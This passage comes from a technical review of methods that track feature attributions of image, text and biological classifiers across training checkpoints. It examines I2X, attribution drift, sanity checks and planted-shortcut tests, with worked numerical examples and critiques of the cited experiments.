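The evidence for each image has changed entirely, but the averages are identical. Dhayalkar's drift would detect this exchange because it compares each text with its earlier version before averaging. The average can still hide a change that affects only a few texts. If 25 of the 500 probe texts have a drift of 1 and the others have none, the average is only 0.05. Reporting the share of texts with high drift alongside the average would reveal such changes.

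Sengupta and colleagues' figures for classifiers are hard to interpret because the paper's text and main table label them differently. With integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one, the figure is 0.68 for a classifier of brain recordings and 0.32 for a classifier of human activities. The text describes these as reliability scores, which would make the activity classifier the less stable of the two, but the table lists them as drift, which would make it the more stable.

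The paper also points out that an explanation method that gives the same answer for every input and every model would get a perfect score. High stability is therefore useful only if the attributions also respond to what the classifier does.

### From noise to an ordered pattern

Averaging is more appropriate for questions about a whole class. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) describes a small convolutional network that predicts whether an elliptic curve (an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1) has rank 0 or 1. A curve has finitely many rational solutions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1.

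The input is a list of 1,229 numbers, one for each prime p below 10,000. Each number measures how far the number of solutions to the curve's equation modulo p is from p + 1. A single curve's list looks like noise, but the average over many curves of the same rank shows waves that differ between ranks, most clearly at small primes.

Qi trained the network on 13,872 curves for ten epochs, and it classified 99.88% of the test curves correctly. At each checkpoint, Qi calculated how strongly each class's logit responded to the number at each prime, averaged over the test curves the network assigned to that class. Qi then divided by the largest value, which left only the shape of the pattern.

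This saliency pattern was noise at epoch 1. By epoch 4, it was smooth, with waves at primes below about 4,000, and the pattern for one class was nearly the mirror image of the pattern for the other. It kept changing after that, and by epoch 7 it was concentrated at small primes and faded towards zero at large ones. An epoch here is only about 27 updates, so these changes took fewer than 200 updates.

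In this task, unlike most image tasks, mathematicians already knew at which primes the classes differ. The network's sensitivity moved towards those primes, which is some reason to think that the change was an improvement. Howard and colleagues claim only that the network gives weight to a region where mathematicians already knew of a signal, not that it discovered the waves itself.

### Settling on a shortcut

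Dhayalkar's second experiment also has a known signal, but a misleading one. Dhayalkar added a made-up token to the start of 80% of the training texts, a different one for each label. A classifier could get most of the training texts right from the token alone. The validation texts had no such tokens. The table shows the average peak validation accuracy, in per cent.

| Model and task | Normal training | With planted tokens |
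|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.9 | 84.6 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 92.1 | 90.6 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.4 | 88.8 |

The planted tokens lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points. Without the normal runs for comparison, though, nothing about 89.9% would suggest a problem.

Dhayalkar tested whether the models used the planted tokens by measuring the tokens' share of the total attribution in 200 training texts that contained them. In the plotted runs, which show one representative seed per setting, this share peaked near epoch 3. Dhayalkar does not report the size of the share in the paper's text. The experiment also has no control with a planted token unrelated to the label, which would show how much attribution an unfamiliar token at the start of a text receives even when it does not help predict the label.

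The stabilization point was epoch 3 in all 12 of these runs, as in normal training, so it did not separate models with a shortcut from those without one. Even a better rule might have missed the difference, because the 500 texts used to measure drift contained no planted tokens. The attribution share revealed the shortcut, but calculating it required knowing which tokens to look for.

Dhayalkar suggests that stopping training near the stabilization point may make a model more robust on unfamiliar data, but neither experiment tests this. In the second experiment, stopping there would mean keeping a checkpoint from about when the planted tokens had their largest share of the attribution.

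The evidence a classifier relies on may be very stable if it is a shortcut. Once the classifier confidently predicts the right label from a token planted in a text, the loss on that text and its gradients are close to zero. Further training on such texts then does almost nothing to make the classifier use other features.

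## How are changes in features tied to changes in confidence?

Measures of attribution drift can show that a classifier's evidence changed between two checkpoints, but not how that change affected its answers. If the top stroke of a 7 becomes more important, the probability of a 7 may rise while that of a 2 or a 1 falls, or it may hardly change. Li and colleagues designed I2X ("Interpretability to Explainability") to connect changes in attribution to changes in confidence. For each interval between checkpoints, it measures how the attribution to each kind of image patch changed and how the class probabilities changed, then fits a linear equation that predicts the probability changes from the attribution changes.

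### From image patches to coefficients

The method has five steps:

1. Run the probe images through the finished network. At each cell of a convolutional layer's grid, the feature maps supply a list of numbers that describes one patch of the image. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens these lists by keeping only the directions along which they vary most. K-means then sorts the patches into K groups. It places K centres, assigns every patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats until the centres settle. These centres are the prototypes. Li and colleagues used 32 for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10.
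2. At every checkpoint, make a Grad-CAM map of each probe image. A prototype's intensity in an image is the average Grad-CAM score of the patches assigned to that prototype.
3. Subtract each intensity from its value at the next checkpoint. I2X keeps the increases and discards the decreases.
4. For each image, list how much the probability of every class changed over the same interval. A clustering method called HDBSCAN groups images with similar lists. It looks for dense regions in the data, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters, and it can leave unusual images out of every cluster.
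5. Make a table π of the increases in intensity, with one row per cluster and one column per prototype, and a table C of the changes in confidence, with one row per cluster and one column per class. Ridge regression then gives the coefficients β:

β = (πᵀπ + λI)⁻¹ πᵀC

Each coefficient estimates how much confidence in one class changes when the intensity of one prototype rises by one unit. The penalty λ keeps the coefficients small, and I is the identity matrix. Repeating the calculation for every interval shows which classes each prototype supported and when.

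In the invented example below, the finished network has two prototypes, a top stroke and a slanted stroke, and there are two classes, 7 and 2. One image of a 7 has four patches:

| Patch | Prototype | Grad-CAM score, earlier checkpoint | Grad-CAM score, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top stroke | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Top stroke | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Slant | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Slant | 0.3 | 0.2 |

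The top stroke's intensity rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The slant's intensity stays at 0.2 because the changes in its two patches cancel out.

Suppose HDBSCAN finds three clusters of images, and this 7 belongs to the first. The table shows average changes within each cluster.

| Cluster | Increase in top stroke | Increase in slant | Change in p(7) | Change in p(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
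| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ set to 0.08, the formula gives two equations for the class 7, where a is the coefficient of the top stroke and b is that of the slant:

0.40a + 0.16b = 0.12

0.16a + 0.40b = 0

The 0.40 is the penalty plus 0.32, the sum of the squared entries in a prototype's column. The 0.16 comes from the overlap between the two columns in cluster 3, and the right-hand sides come from multiplying each column by the changes in p(7). The solution is a = 0.36 and b = −0.14, so confidence in 7 tends to rise with the top stroke and fall with the slant. The coefficients for 2 are the same with opposite signs because the two probabilities add up to one.

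Without the penalty, the coefficients would be 0.50 and −0.25, which reproduce all three changes exactly. The penalty makes the coefficients smaller and steadier but somewhat less accurate.

### How ResNet-50 came to separate 7 from other digits

Li and colleagues applied I2X to ResNet-50 on MNIST and examined the digit 7 most closely. All 7s shared some prototypes, such as the horizontal and slanted strokes. Other prototypes appeared only in certain groups of 7s and reflected different ways of writing the digit.

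The network separated 7 early from 2 and 6, whose prototypes differ clearly from those of a 7. The digits 1 and 9 share several prototypes with 7, and the network separated them later. According to the paper, no prototype clearly distinguished 7 from 9 until checkpoint T31, when P-18 began to do so, or 7 from 1 until T43, when P-20 did. (The numbers after "P" are only labels for the clusters that K-means found.)

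P-20, the corner at the centre right of a 7, was the prototype with which the network began to separate 7 from 2, and it remained reliable evidence for 7 in that comparison. Because the network was already using this corner before T43, the corner can explain the late separation of 7 from 1 only if it began to count against 1 long after it began to count against 2.

Another prototype, P-26, sometimes supported 7 and sometimes 2 during training. Li and colleagues call such a prototype uncertain. When P-19 became additional evidence for 7, P-26 switched to supporting 2. Li and colleagues conclude that the network classifies by combining prototypes, and that the role of a shared prototype depends on which others the network already uses.

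The checkpoint labels don't fit the stated settings. Analyzing the classifier every 40 updates would give only about 23 checkpoints after the untrained one, so T31 and T43 would fall after the end of training. Using batches of 64 instead of 128 would give about 46 checkpoints, enough to include both labels, but several other changes to the settings would also give enough. The reported order of the separations may still be right, but we can't reliably convert these labels into numbers of updates.

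### A second run with other prototypes

Li and colleagues then retrained the network from scratch. This time it began to separate 7 from 2 with P-16, a dot at the upper centre of the image. It also came to use an uncertain prototype, P-17, which both digits share. In the first run, P-19 had supported 7 whenever P-26 switched to supporting 2. In the second run, no other prototype compensated for P-17 in this way, and the network mistook more of the 7s in the test set for 2s than the first had.

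The paper attributes the different strategy to the order of the training images. Training from scratch normally changes the initial weights too, so the comparison isolates the effect of order only if both runs began with the same weights. K-means can also group the patches differently when it starts from different centres or is applied to a different finished network. It may split a stroke that formed one prototype in the first analysis between two in the second, and prototypes with the same number may represent different patterns. The positions of the patches are better evidence that the strategies differed, since a corner at the centre right and a dot at the upper centre are in different parts of the image.

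The evidence linking P-17 to the extra errors comes from a single pair of runs. The two networks could differ in other ways that might lead one to confuse more 7s with 2s. The uncertain prototype is a plausible cause, and Li and colleagues then tested it by changing the training data.

### Why intensity and confidence may rise together anyway

An intensity is a Grad-CAM score, and in ResNet-50 these scores are closely tied to the logit. The network averages each of its last feature maps over the grid, then calculates each logit as a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. If Grad-CAM uses these feature maps, a class's scores add up exactly to its logit minus the constant, as long as the scores aren't rescaled and negative ones aren't set to zero.

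In the example with four patches, the scores add up to 1.0 at the earlier checkpoint and 1.8 at the later one. If the constant has not changed, the logit has risen by 0.8. The top stroke accounts for all of this increase, because its two patches gained 0.4 each. The regression would show that higher intensity in the top stroke goes with greater confidence in 7, but this follows from the definition of the scores.

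Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which weakens the connection between the map and the logit. Many programs also rescale each map so that its highest score is 1, which creates a different problem. If the evidence from every patch doubles, the logit may rise a lot while the rescaled map stays the same, leaving I2X with no change in intensity to explain the change in confidence.

*A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability* (2020) measured the size and spread of activation maps while an image classifier trained. The size of the active areas hardly changed after a very short initial phase. The paper interprets this to mean that the network fixed the areas early, and that later training mainly adjusted the weights between the features in those areas and the logits.

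The same study trained another network with a penalty that favoured compact maps. The active areas shrank by 20% and became much more spread out across the image, and accuracy fell slightly. For one example image, both networks gave the same class a probability of 0.999, but the highest logit was 20.1 in the ordinary network and 80.8 in the penalised one. Two networks can therefore be equally confident with quite different maps and logits, so the coefficients from one may not apply to the other.

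### When the map changes its subject

I2X makes each map for the class that the network predicts at that checkpoint, and this class can change between checkpoints. Suppose the logits for an image of a 7 are 1.0 for 7 and 1.1 for 2, and at the next checkpoint they are 1.2 and 1.1. The probability of a 7 rises only from 0.48 to 0.52, but the predicted class switches from 2 to 7, so the map changes from showing evidence for a 2 to showing evidence for a 7.

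If the top stroke counts against a 2, Grad-CAM gives it a score of 0 in the earlier map. In the later map, it might score 0.5. I2X would then record a large increase in intensity even if the stroke's contribution to the logit for 7 had stayed the same.

Such switches are most common early in training and among images close to the boundary between two classes, which are the images that matter most for finding when the classifier learns to tell 7 from 2. Making every map for the correct class would remove the problem. To compare 7 and 2, a map of the difference between their logits would be better still, because it would show the evidence that separates them.

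### What the final prototypes leave out

Every prototype comes from the finished network, so P-20's intensity at an early checkpoint measures only how much attribution fell where the finished network has P-20. The early network may have used something else there, such as the total amount of ink.

If the network later stopped using that feature, I2X would divide the feature's attribution among the prototypes that happen to lie in the same patches, so the early history would seem to involve features that formed later. Järve and colleagues could detect short-lived early features because they took reference features from checkpoints throughout training, not just the last one.

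I2X would benefit from a similar check. A researcher could run K-means on the patches of an early checkpoint as well, repeat the regression with those prototypes, and see whether the account of the early intervals changes. If the same corner still separates 7 from 2, the result doesn't depend on taking the prototypes from the finished network.

### How much the regression decides by itself

Discarding decreases can make the regression attribute one prototype's effect to another. In the example with three clusters, the entry for the top stroke in cluster 2 is 0. Suppose its intensity fell by 0.4 and I2X replaced that fall with 0. Confidence in 7 also fell in this cluster, and the loss of the top stroke is an obvious explanation. But the regression's input for the top stroke is 0, so it attributes the drop in confidence to the slant, the only prototype whose intensity rose. The table shows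 the coefficients for 7 with λ still at 0.08.

| Treatment of the fall | Top stroke | Slant |
|---|---|---|
| I2X records 0 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| The record keeps −0.4 | 0.29 | 0 |

With the fall included, the slant no longer seems to favour a 2 at all.

There may also be too few clusters for the regression. With 32 prototypes, the regression has 32 unknown coefficients for each class, so it needs at least 32 sufficiently different clusters to determine them. On CIFAR-10, it needs at least 128 clusters. HDBSCAN sets the number of clusters from the data, so it may find only a few in an interval where most images changed in similar ways.

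As Hastie explains in *Ridge Regularization* (2020), when a regression has more coefficients than rows of data, infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly. The ridge penalty makes the solution unique by favouring small coefficients. It also gives identical coefficients to prototypes with identical columns, and draws the coefficients of correlated prototypes towards each other.

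Suppose HDBSCAN finds only one cluster in some interval, and in that cluster the top stroke and the slant both rise by 0.4 while the probability of a 7 rises by 0.2. The increase in probability could come from the stroke alone, the slant alone, or both in any proportion. Ridge regression with the same penalty gives each feature a coefficient of 0.20. The coefficients are equal because of the penalty, so they don't show how the network used the two features.

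These effects could make a prototype look uncertain when it isn't. If this interval came straight after the one with three clusters, the coefficient of the slant for 7 would go from −0.14 to 0.20, and the slant would appear to switch from supporting 2 to supporting 7. But the coefficient would be negative at first only because I2X discarded the fall in the top stroke, and positive later only because the data could not distinguish the two strokes. P-26 may really have changed roles, but a researcher would have to rule out these effects before relying on its switches.

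The coefficients can also reflect changes unrelated to the prototypes. Ordinary linear models include a constant, the intercept, to account for changes shared by all rows. Hastie notes that analysts usually leave the intercept out of the penalty, or achieve the same effect by first subtracting each column's average from its values. The I2X formula has no intercept. If confidence in 7 rose by 0.1 in all three clusters of the original example, regardless of how their prototypes changed, the formula would give the top stroke and the slant coefficients of 0.14 each, whereas both would be 0 with an intercept.

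Confidence often grows for all examples as the weights grow. Subtracting the averages from both tables before the regression would keep the formula from attributing that growth to whichever prototypes were rising at the time.

Grouping the images by their changes in confidence causes a less obvious distortion. Suppose there are eight images and one prototype, whose intensity rises by 0.4 in four of them and stays the same in the rest. Confidence in 7 rises by 0.2 in three of the images where the intensity rises and in one where it doesn't. Confidence stays the same in the other four images.

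Clustering by confidence puts the four images on which the classifier's confidence rose in one group and the four on which it did not in another. The average increase in intensity is 0.3 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Without a penalty, the I2X formula gives a coefficient of 0.60 for the two clusters and 0.38 for the eight images taken separately. Clustering exaggerates the relation because averaging hides the images that don't fit it, such as the one on which confidence rose but intensity did not.

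A regression on individual images would avoid this, and the MNIST probe set has 6,000 images for 32 prototypes. It would also show how well changes in intensity predict changes in confidence for single images. If the predictions are poor, a clear pattern among the cluster averages would explain little about any one decision. Another test would be to fit the coefficients on half of the images and use them to predict the changes in confidence for the other half.

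### Removing images that contain a suspect prototype

The fine-tuning experiments don't depend on the coefficients being accurate, because they measure the effect of changing the training data. Li and colleagues trained the second MNIST network further on either the whole probe set (a tenth of the training data) or a curated version without the images that contained the network's uncertain prototype, P-17. They repeated each experiment five times.

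After one epoch, the networks trained on the whole set confused 2 and 7 an average of 14.80 times, counting errors in both directions. Those trained on the curated set averaged 9.80 confusions, with a standard deviation of 2.93. The MNIST test set has about 2,060 images of these two digits, so the confusion rates were about 0.7% and 0.5%. Overall accuracy was 98.52% with the whole set and 98.67% with the curated set.

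The advantage was much smaller after a second epoch. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Images used in the two epochs | Accuracy (%) | Confusions of 2 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All, then all | 98.46 ± 0.31 | 9.60 ± 2.87 |
| Curated, then curated | 98.31 ± 0.63 | 9.00 ± 4.90 |
| Curated, then all | 98.64 ± 0.12 | 8.40 ± 1.85 |

A second epoch on the whole set reduced confusions from 14.80 to 9.60, slightly below the level after one epoch on the curated set. Most of the original difference could therefore be because training on the curated set reduces confusions faster.

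Li and colleagues prefer the last schedule, which had the fewest confusions and the smallest spread. It had 1.2 fewer confusions than ordinary training, but that difference would typically vary by about 1.5 (its standard error) if the experiment were repeated, so it is weak evidence of any effect.

The spreads are uncertain too. Li and colleagues suggest that two epochs on the curated set gave unstable results because the networks began to explore strategies that the earlier analysis did not cover. The variance in that condition was about three times that of ordinary training, but with only five networks in each condition, chance alone can easily produce such a ratio. Errors from 7 to 2 averaged 6.40 with a standard deviation of 5.95, so the five networks must have differed greatly.

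### Orange cats and closed fours

Li and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and with InceptionV3, another convolutional network, on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the most influential uncertain prototype was P-72, an edge between black and orange regions. It contributed to confusion between orange cats and similarly coloured dogs. The curated set excluded the cat and dog images that contained this edge.

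In InceptionV3, the suspected feature was P-7, the arc at the upper right of a 9. The arc also appears in 4s written with strokes that meet at the top. In both cases, two epochs on the whole probe set were compared with one curated epoch followed by one epoch on the whole set.

| Network and data | Measure | All, then all | Curated, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 81.43 ± 2.79 | 84.02 ± 2.70 |
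| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Confusions of cat and dog | 261.20 ± 30.77 | 238.60 ± 21.90 |
| InceptionV3, MNIST | Accuracy (%) | 99.13 ± 0.29 | 99.11 ± 0.27 |
| InceptionV3, MNIST | Confusions of 4 and 9 | 12.60 | 10.80 |

The number of confusions fell in both experiments, as it did for 2 and 7. The agreement across three cases is encouraging, but none is convincing by itself. For cats and dogs, the difference is 22.6 with a standard error of about 17, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points with a standard error of about 1.7. The fall from 12.60 to 10.80 is less than two images in a test set of 10,000, and accuracy did not improve in that case.

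The accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 also doesn't fit the explanation very well. A gain of 2.59 points means about 259 more correct answers among 10,000 test images, and only about 23 of these came from fewer confusions between cats and dogs. Removing pictures of orange cats and dogs could help with other classes indirectly, but P-72 was supposed to matter because of those two animals. The improvement may have more to do with a general effect of changing the data, or with chance.

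### What was missing from the comparison

None of Li and colleagues' experiments includes a control with the same number of images removed at random. Apart from the suspect prototype, a curated epoch differs from a full one because it has fewer images, and so fewer updates, and it may have a different balance of classes. On CIFAR-10, the removed images were all cats and dogs, so the network spent an epoch with fewer examples of the two classes whose confusions were counted. That may have made it less likely to answer "cat" or "dog" for any picture.

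Removing the same number of randomly chosen cats and dogs would control for this. The random removal should be repeated many times, because some random sets will reduce the confusion more than others. A second control would remove images that contain a prototype that I2X classifies as reliable. If removing the images with P-72 reduces the confusion more than either control, there is a good case that I2X identified a specific source of the confusion.

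*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) made a comparison of this kind, but it removed features from finished language models instead of images from training data. The features seemed to help the models learn a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers switched off each set of these features and, for comparison, 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features were active. In all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder design, switching off the chosen features lowered accuracy by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points, which was more than the average drop for the random sets.

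Even with such controls, removing whole images would not isolate the prototype, because an image of an orange cat also contains ears, fur and a background. A more specific experiment would keep every image and cover only the patches assigned to P-72.

The existing results support a limited practical claim, that someone trying to fix a particular confusion could reasonably use I2X to decide which images to inspect first. I2X flagged a prototype and used the training record to pick images containing it. Those images seem to have affected how often the second MNIST network confused 2 and 7 after one more epoch, and leaving them out for an epoch did no visible harm to overall accuracy.

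The experiments do not test the training history that I2X reconstructs. Fine-tuning took place after training ended, so it can't show that P-20 caused the early separation of 7 from 2, or that the network separated 1 late because 1 shared prototypes with 7. Testing those claims requires intervening at the checkpoints where the changes occurred.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) estimates how much a language model depends on a feature at each point in training. It uses a crosscoder to obtain one set of features for several checkpoints, sets a feature's activity to zero at each checkpoint in turn, and measures how the model's preference for a correct word over a wrong one changes. This method doesn't require a regression on changes that happened to occur together.

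An equivalent test of I2X would replace the activity in the patches assigned to P-20 with its average over the probe set, then measure how much the gap between the logits for 7 and 2 shrinks. If P-20 separated these digits first, the gap should shrink at an early checkpoint, while the gap between 7 and 1 should barely change until much later. To test whether the network needed that corner to learn the distinction, a researcher would also need a forked run with the corner covered in the training images.

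## Do tracked attributions match the evidence a classifier really uses?

I2X and the measures of drift both assume that an attribution map shows the evidence behind a classifier's output. This is hard to check on ordinary images because nobody knows what evidence the classifier used. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that if attributions do badly in a test on ordinary data, they may be wrong, or the test may fail to identify correct ones. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting a feature themselves, so that they know what the map should show.

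### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

An earlier and weaker test checks only whether a map depends on training at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks to memorise more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the real labels. If a method's maps are much the same in either comparison, they can't be showing what the network learned.

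Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps when every weight was random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original ones almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image stays visible whatever the gradients are. Dhayalkar's drift measure for text also multiplies gradients by inputs and drops the signs, so some of its low drift could come from the texts instead of the model.

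This test suits training records because the first checkpoint has random weights. A method that fails the test would produce maps that barely change across checkpoints, which could be mistaken for a sign that the classifier settled early on the evidence it uses. When Sengupta and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the maps scored 0.987 out of 1 for stability across checkpoints, but they mainly highlighted edges.

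Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that an attribution method works. Maps of random noise do very well on the layer-by-layer version because they change completely every time (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, 2022). Failing isn't conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the data. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks that the paper designed to control for this.

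### A mark the classifier cannot do without

A planted feature is a fair test only if the classifier has to use it. In the planted-token test in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, a model could still classify the texts by their ordinary words. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed such alternatives. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and gave each photograph a random label, so that nothing about the bird predicted the label. They then altered every photograph with one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that scores well above 50% on new photographs must be using the alteration.

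The team trained 100 networks, each on one pair of species and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. For the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the area that the alteration could affect. If this area covers 10% of a picture and its scores add up to 12 out of a total of 40, its share is 30%. That is three times what a random map would give, but far short of the 100% that a network with no other useful evidence should produce. They measured the same area in unaltered pictures, because a missing watermark is evidence for the other label.

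None of the five attribution methods consistently assigned close to 100% of the attribution to the altered area. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much a feature adds to the output on average when other features are present or absent. It assigned an average of 69% to the altered area when that area covered 40% of the picture. The methods often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

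Zhou and colleagues also measured attribution at intermediate epochs. Because the labels are random, accuracy roughly measures how much the network relies on the alteration. A network that reads the watermark correctly in half of the pictures and guesses on the rest gets 75% right, and one that reads it correctly in 80% gets 90% right. The altered area's share of attribution should therefore rise with test accuracy. It clearly did for SHAP on watermarked pictures, but for most other combinations of method and alteration, the rise was slight or hard to distinguish from noise.

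Some of these weak trends may be accurate. While a network is memorising random labels, details of individual birds can influence its outputs without making them right, and a faithful map would show that influence. But this doesn't explain why the maps still fell short when accuracy was nearly perfect.

Real classifiers usually rely on several features at once. To imitate this, the team made the labels predictable from the birds to varying degrees. Suppose a perfect classifier could get at most 80% right from the bird alone. Adding the alteration raises accuracy to 100%, a gain of 50 points if the classifier had no information before and at least 20 points if it already used the bird. The average gain is at least 35 of the total 50 points, so by the theory behind SHAP the alteration should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's share for watermarks did fall as the birds became more informative,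 but its shares for the other alterations showed no such trend, even though SHAP approximates the values that this theory defines.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try their attribution method on a network that must use a known feature before applying it to the network they want to understand. The same advice would apply to anyone planning to track attributions across training, who would also need to check that the attribution to a feature rises when the network relies on it more.

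### Planted features since 2025

Some recent tests are more encouraging. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment that added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10. As the share grew, the network classified patched ships less accurately, and more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) presents a method that edits an example's image or text and tests which edits change the prediction. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

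But a planted mark is often conspicuous, and a map may highlight it for that reason alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a translucent watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with it on half of each, and a third without it. The first group learned to use the watermark. Its AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

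Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Watermarked areas received about twice the average attribution, compared with about the average when the watermark was absent. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. The difference between the first two groups, for which the watermark was informative or uninformative, explained only 2% to 3%. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most attribution.

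The researchers also reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had the high numbers. This doesn't change the picture, but two of the methods, including a version of SHAP, now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond mostly to how conspicuous a feature is. This may be slightly too strong, because an uninformative feature can still affect the output, especially if the network has never seen it before. They also didn't test Grad-CAM. Still, their result makes it unsafe to infer that a network learned a shortcut just because an attribution map highlights a watermark.

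A change in an attribution map across checkpoints is better evidence of what a classifier uses than the map's brightness at one checkpoint, as long as the map shows shares of the total attribution. Raw scores on bright pixels can rise just because the weights have grown. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the share of attribution that SHAP gave to the watermark rose with accuracy. A watermark is equally conspicuous at every epoch, so its appearance alone cannot explain that rise, though it may explain why SHAP gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type.

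Another problem is that a map may highlight the same place in every picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to answer "automobile" when a white square appeared in the corner. On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's highest score was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a saliency map. A map that highlights the corner with or without the square can't show which answers depended on the square. The textbook considers the 92% result a strength of Grad-CAM because the network still relies on the corner when the square is missing. An empty corner may indeed count as evidence against an automobile.

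Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, tested whether attributions follow a classifier's growing reliance on a shortcut. They placed a block of colour, different for each class, in 0% to 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10%, and trained a separate classifier at each level instead of using checkpoints from one run. As a classifier comes to rely on the block, its accuracy on clean pictures falls below its accuracy on pictures with blocks, and real features such as a smile should affect its output less. The table shows the correlation between this accuracy gap and each method's average attribution to real features. A correct method should give a strong positive correlation.

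| Method | Objects and scenes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| PCBM, ResNet-18 version | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| PCBM, CLIP version | −0.62 | 0.71 |
| PCBM, SigLIP version | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |

TCAV measures how the output changes along a direction in the network's activity that represents a concept. PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier and uses that model's weights as attributions. Hide and Seek, which Tokas and colleagues developed, covers the concept in the picture and measures the change in probability, much as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. It succeeds partly by construction, because it measures the effect on the output directly. That is also a good reason to prefer it when there are few enough checkpoints to make the computation practical.

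### Importance histories of an immune-system classifier

*Explainability From Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses attributions to build a history of the evidence in a biological classifier. Its method, EFT, tracks only the attributions, whereas I2X links them to changes in confidence.

The classifiers predict whether a T cell, a type of immune cell, can recognise a particular peptide, or protein fragment. Other cells display peptides on their surface, held in the groove of a molecule called the MHC. The T cell's receptor has two chains, alpha and beta, each with three loops that can touch the peptide or the MHC. The third loop of each chain is especially important for recognition. Each classifier takes the loops and the peptide as strings of letters, one per amino acid (or residue), and outputs the probability that the receptor binds the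 peptide. These predictions could help in designing vaccines and immunotherapies.

Li and colleagues studied four models:

| Model | Type | Source of attributions | Epochs | Epochs between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetTCR-2.2 | Convolutional | Grad-CAM | 200 | 4 |
| MixTCRpred | Transformer | AttnLRP | 50 | 1 |
| TULIP | Transformer | QCAI | 300 | 6 |
| TCR-SRIM | Transformer | Its own contact maps | 200 | 4 |

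AttnLRP and QCAI are attribution methods for transformers. TCR-SRIM needs neither, because it estimates which residues touch each other as a step in making its prediction.

EFT works as follows:

1. At every checkpoint, give each residue in each tracked example an importance score between 0 and 1. The scores of one residue over all checkpoints form its importance trajectory.
2. Mark the residue as active at the checkpoints where its score is in the top part of its own history, such as the top 40%.
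3. Divide each trajectory by its sum, so that only its shape remains, and group similar shapes with K-means.
4. At each checkpoint, average the original scores of the cluster's active residues. This average is the cluster's importance. The cluster is active when its importance exceeds a set fraction of its own peak.
5. Call a cluster dominant when its importance is higher than that of any other cluster and above a fixed minimum.
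6. Merge very small clusters, and any that are never active, into their nearest neighbours.

To describe the clusters, Li and colleagues used TCR-XAI2, a benchmark they assembled from 388 experimentally determined structures of receptors bound to peptides. Some structures contain several copies of the same complex, so the benchmark has 619 samples. Each residue has labels for its role, such as touching the peptide (lying within 5 ångströms, or half a nanometre, of it).

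In NetTCR-2.2, evidence about the peptide and the beta chain's third loop dominated for most of training. MixTCRpred gave more weight to the alpha chain and spread its evidence over more clusters. The models tended to learn from the alpha chain before the beta chain and did not learn from both at once. Li and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the chains. They suggest that without information about the MHC, a model uses one chain as a substitute for it and neglects the other.

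*Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (2025) tested this idea by comparing versions of TULIP with and without the type of MHC as an input. Its measure, the binding region hit rate, is the share of the most important quarter of residues that are also in the quarter closest to the partner molecule. If a loop has 12 residues, and two of the three most important are among the three closest, the hit rate is 0.67. Random scores would average 0.25.

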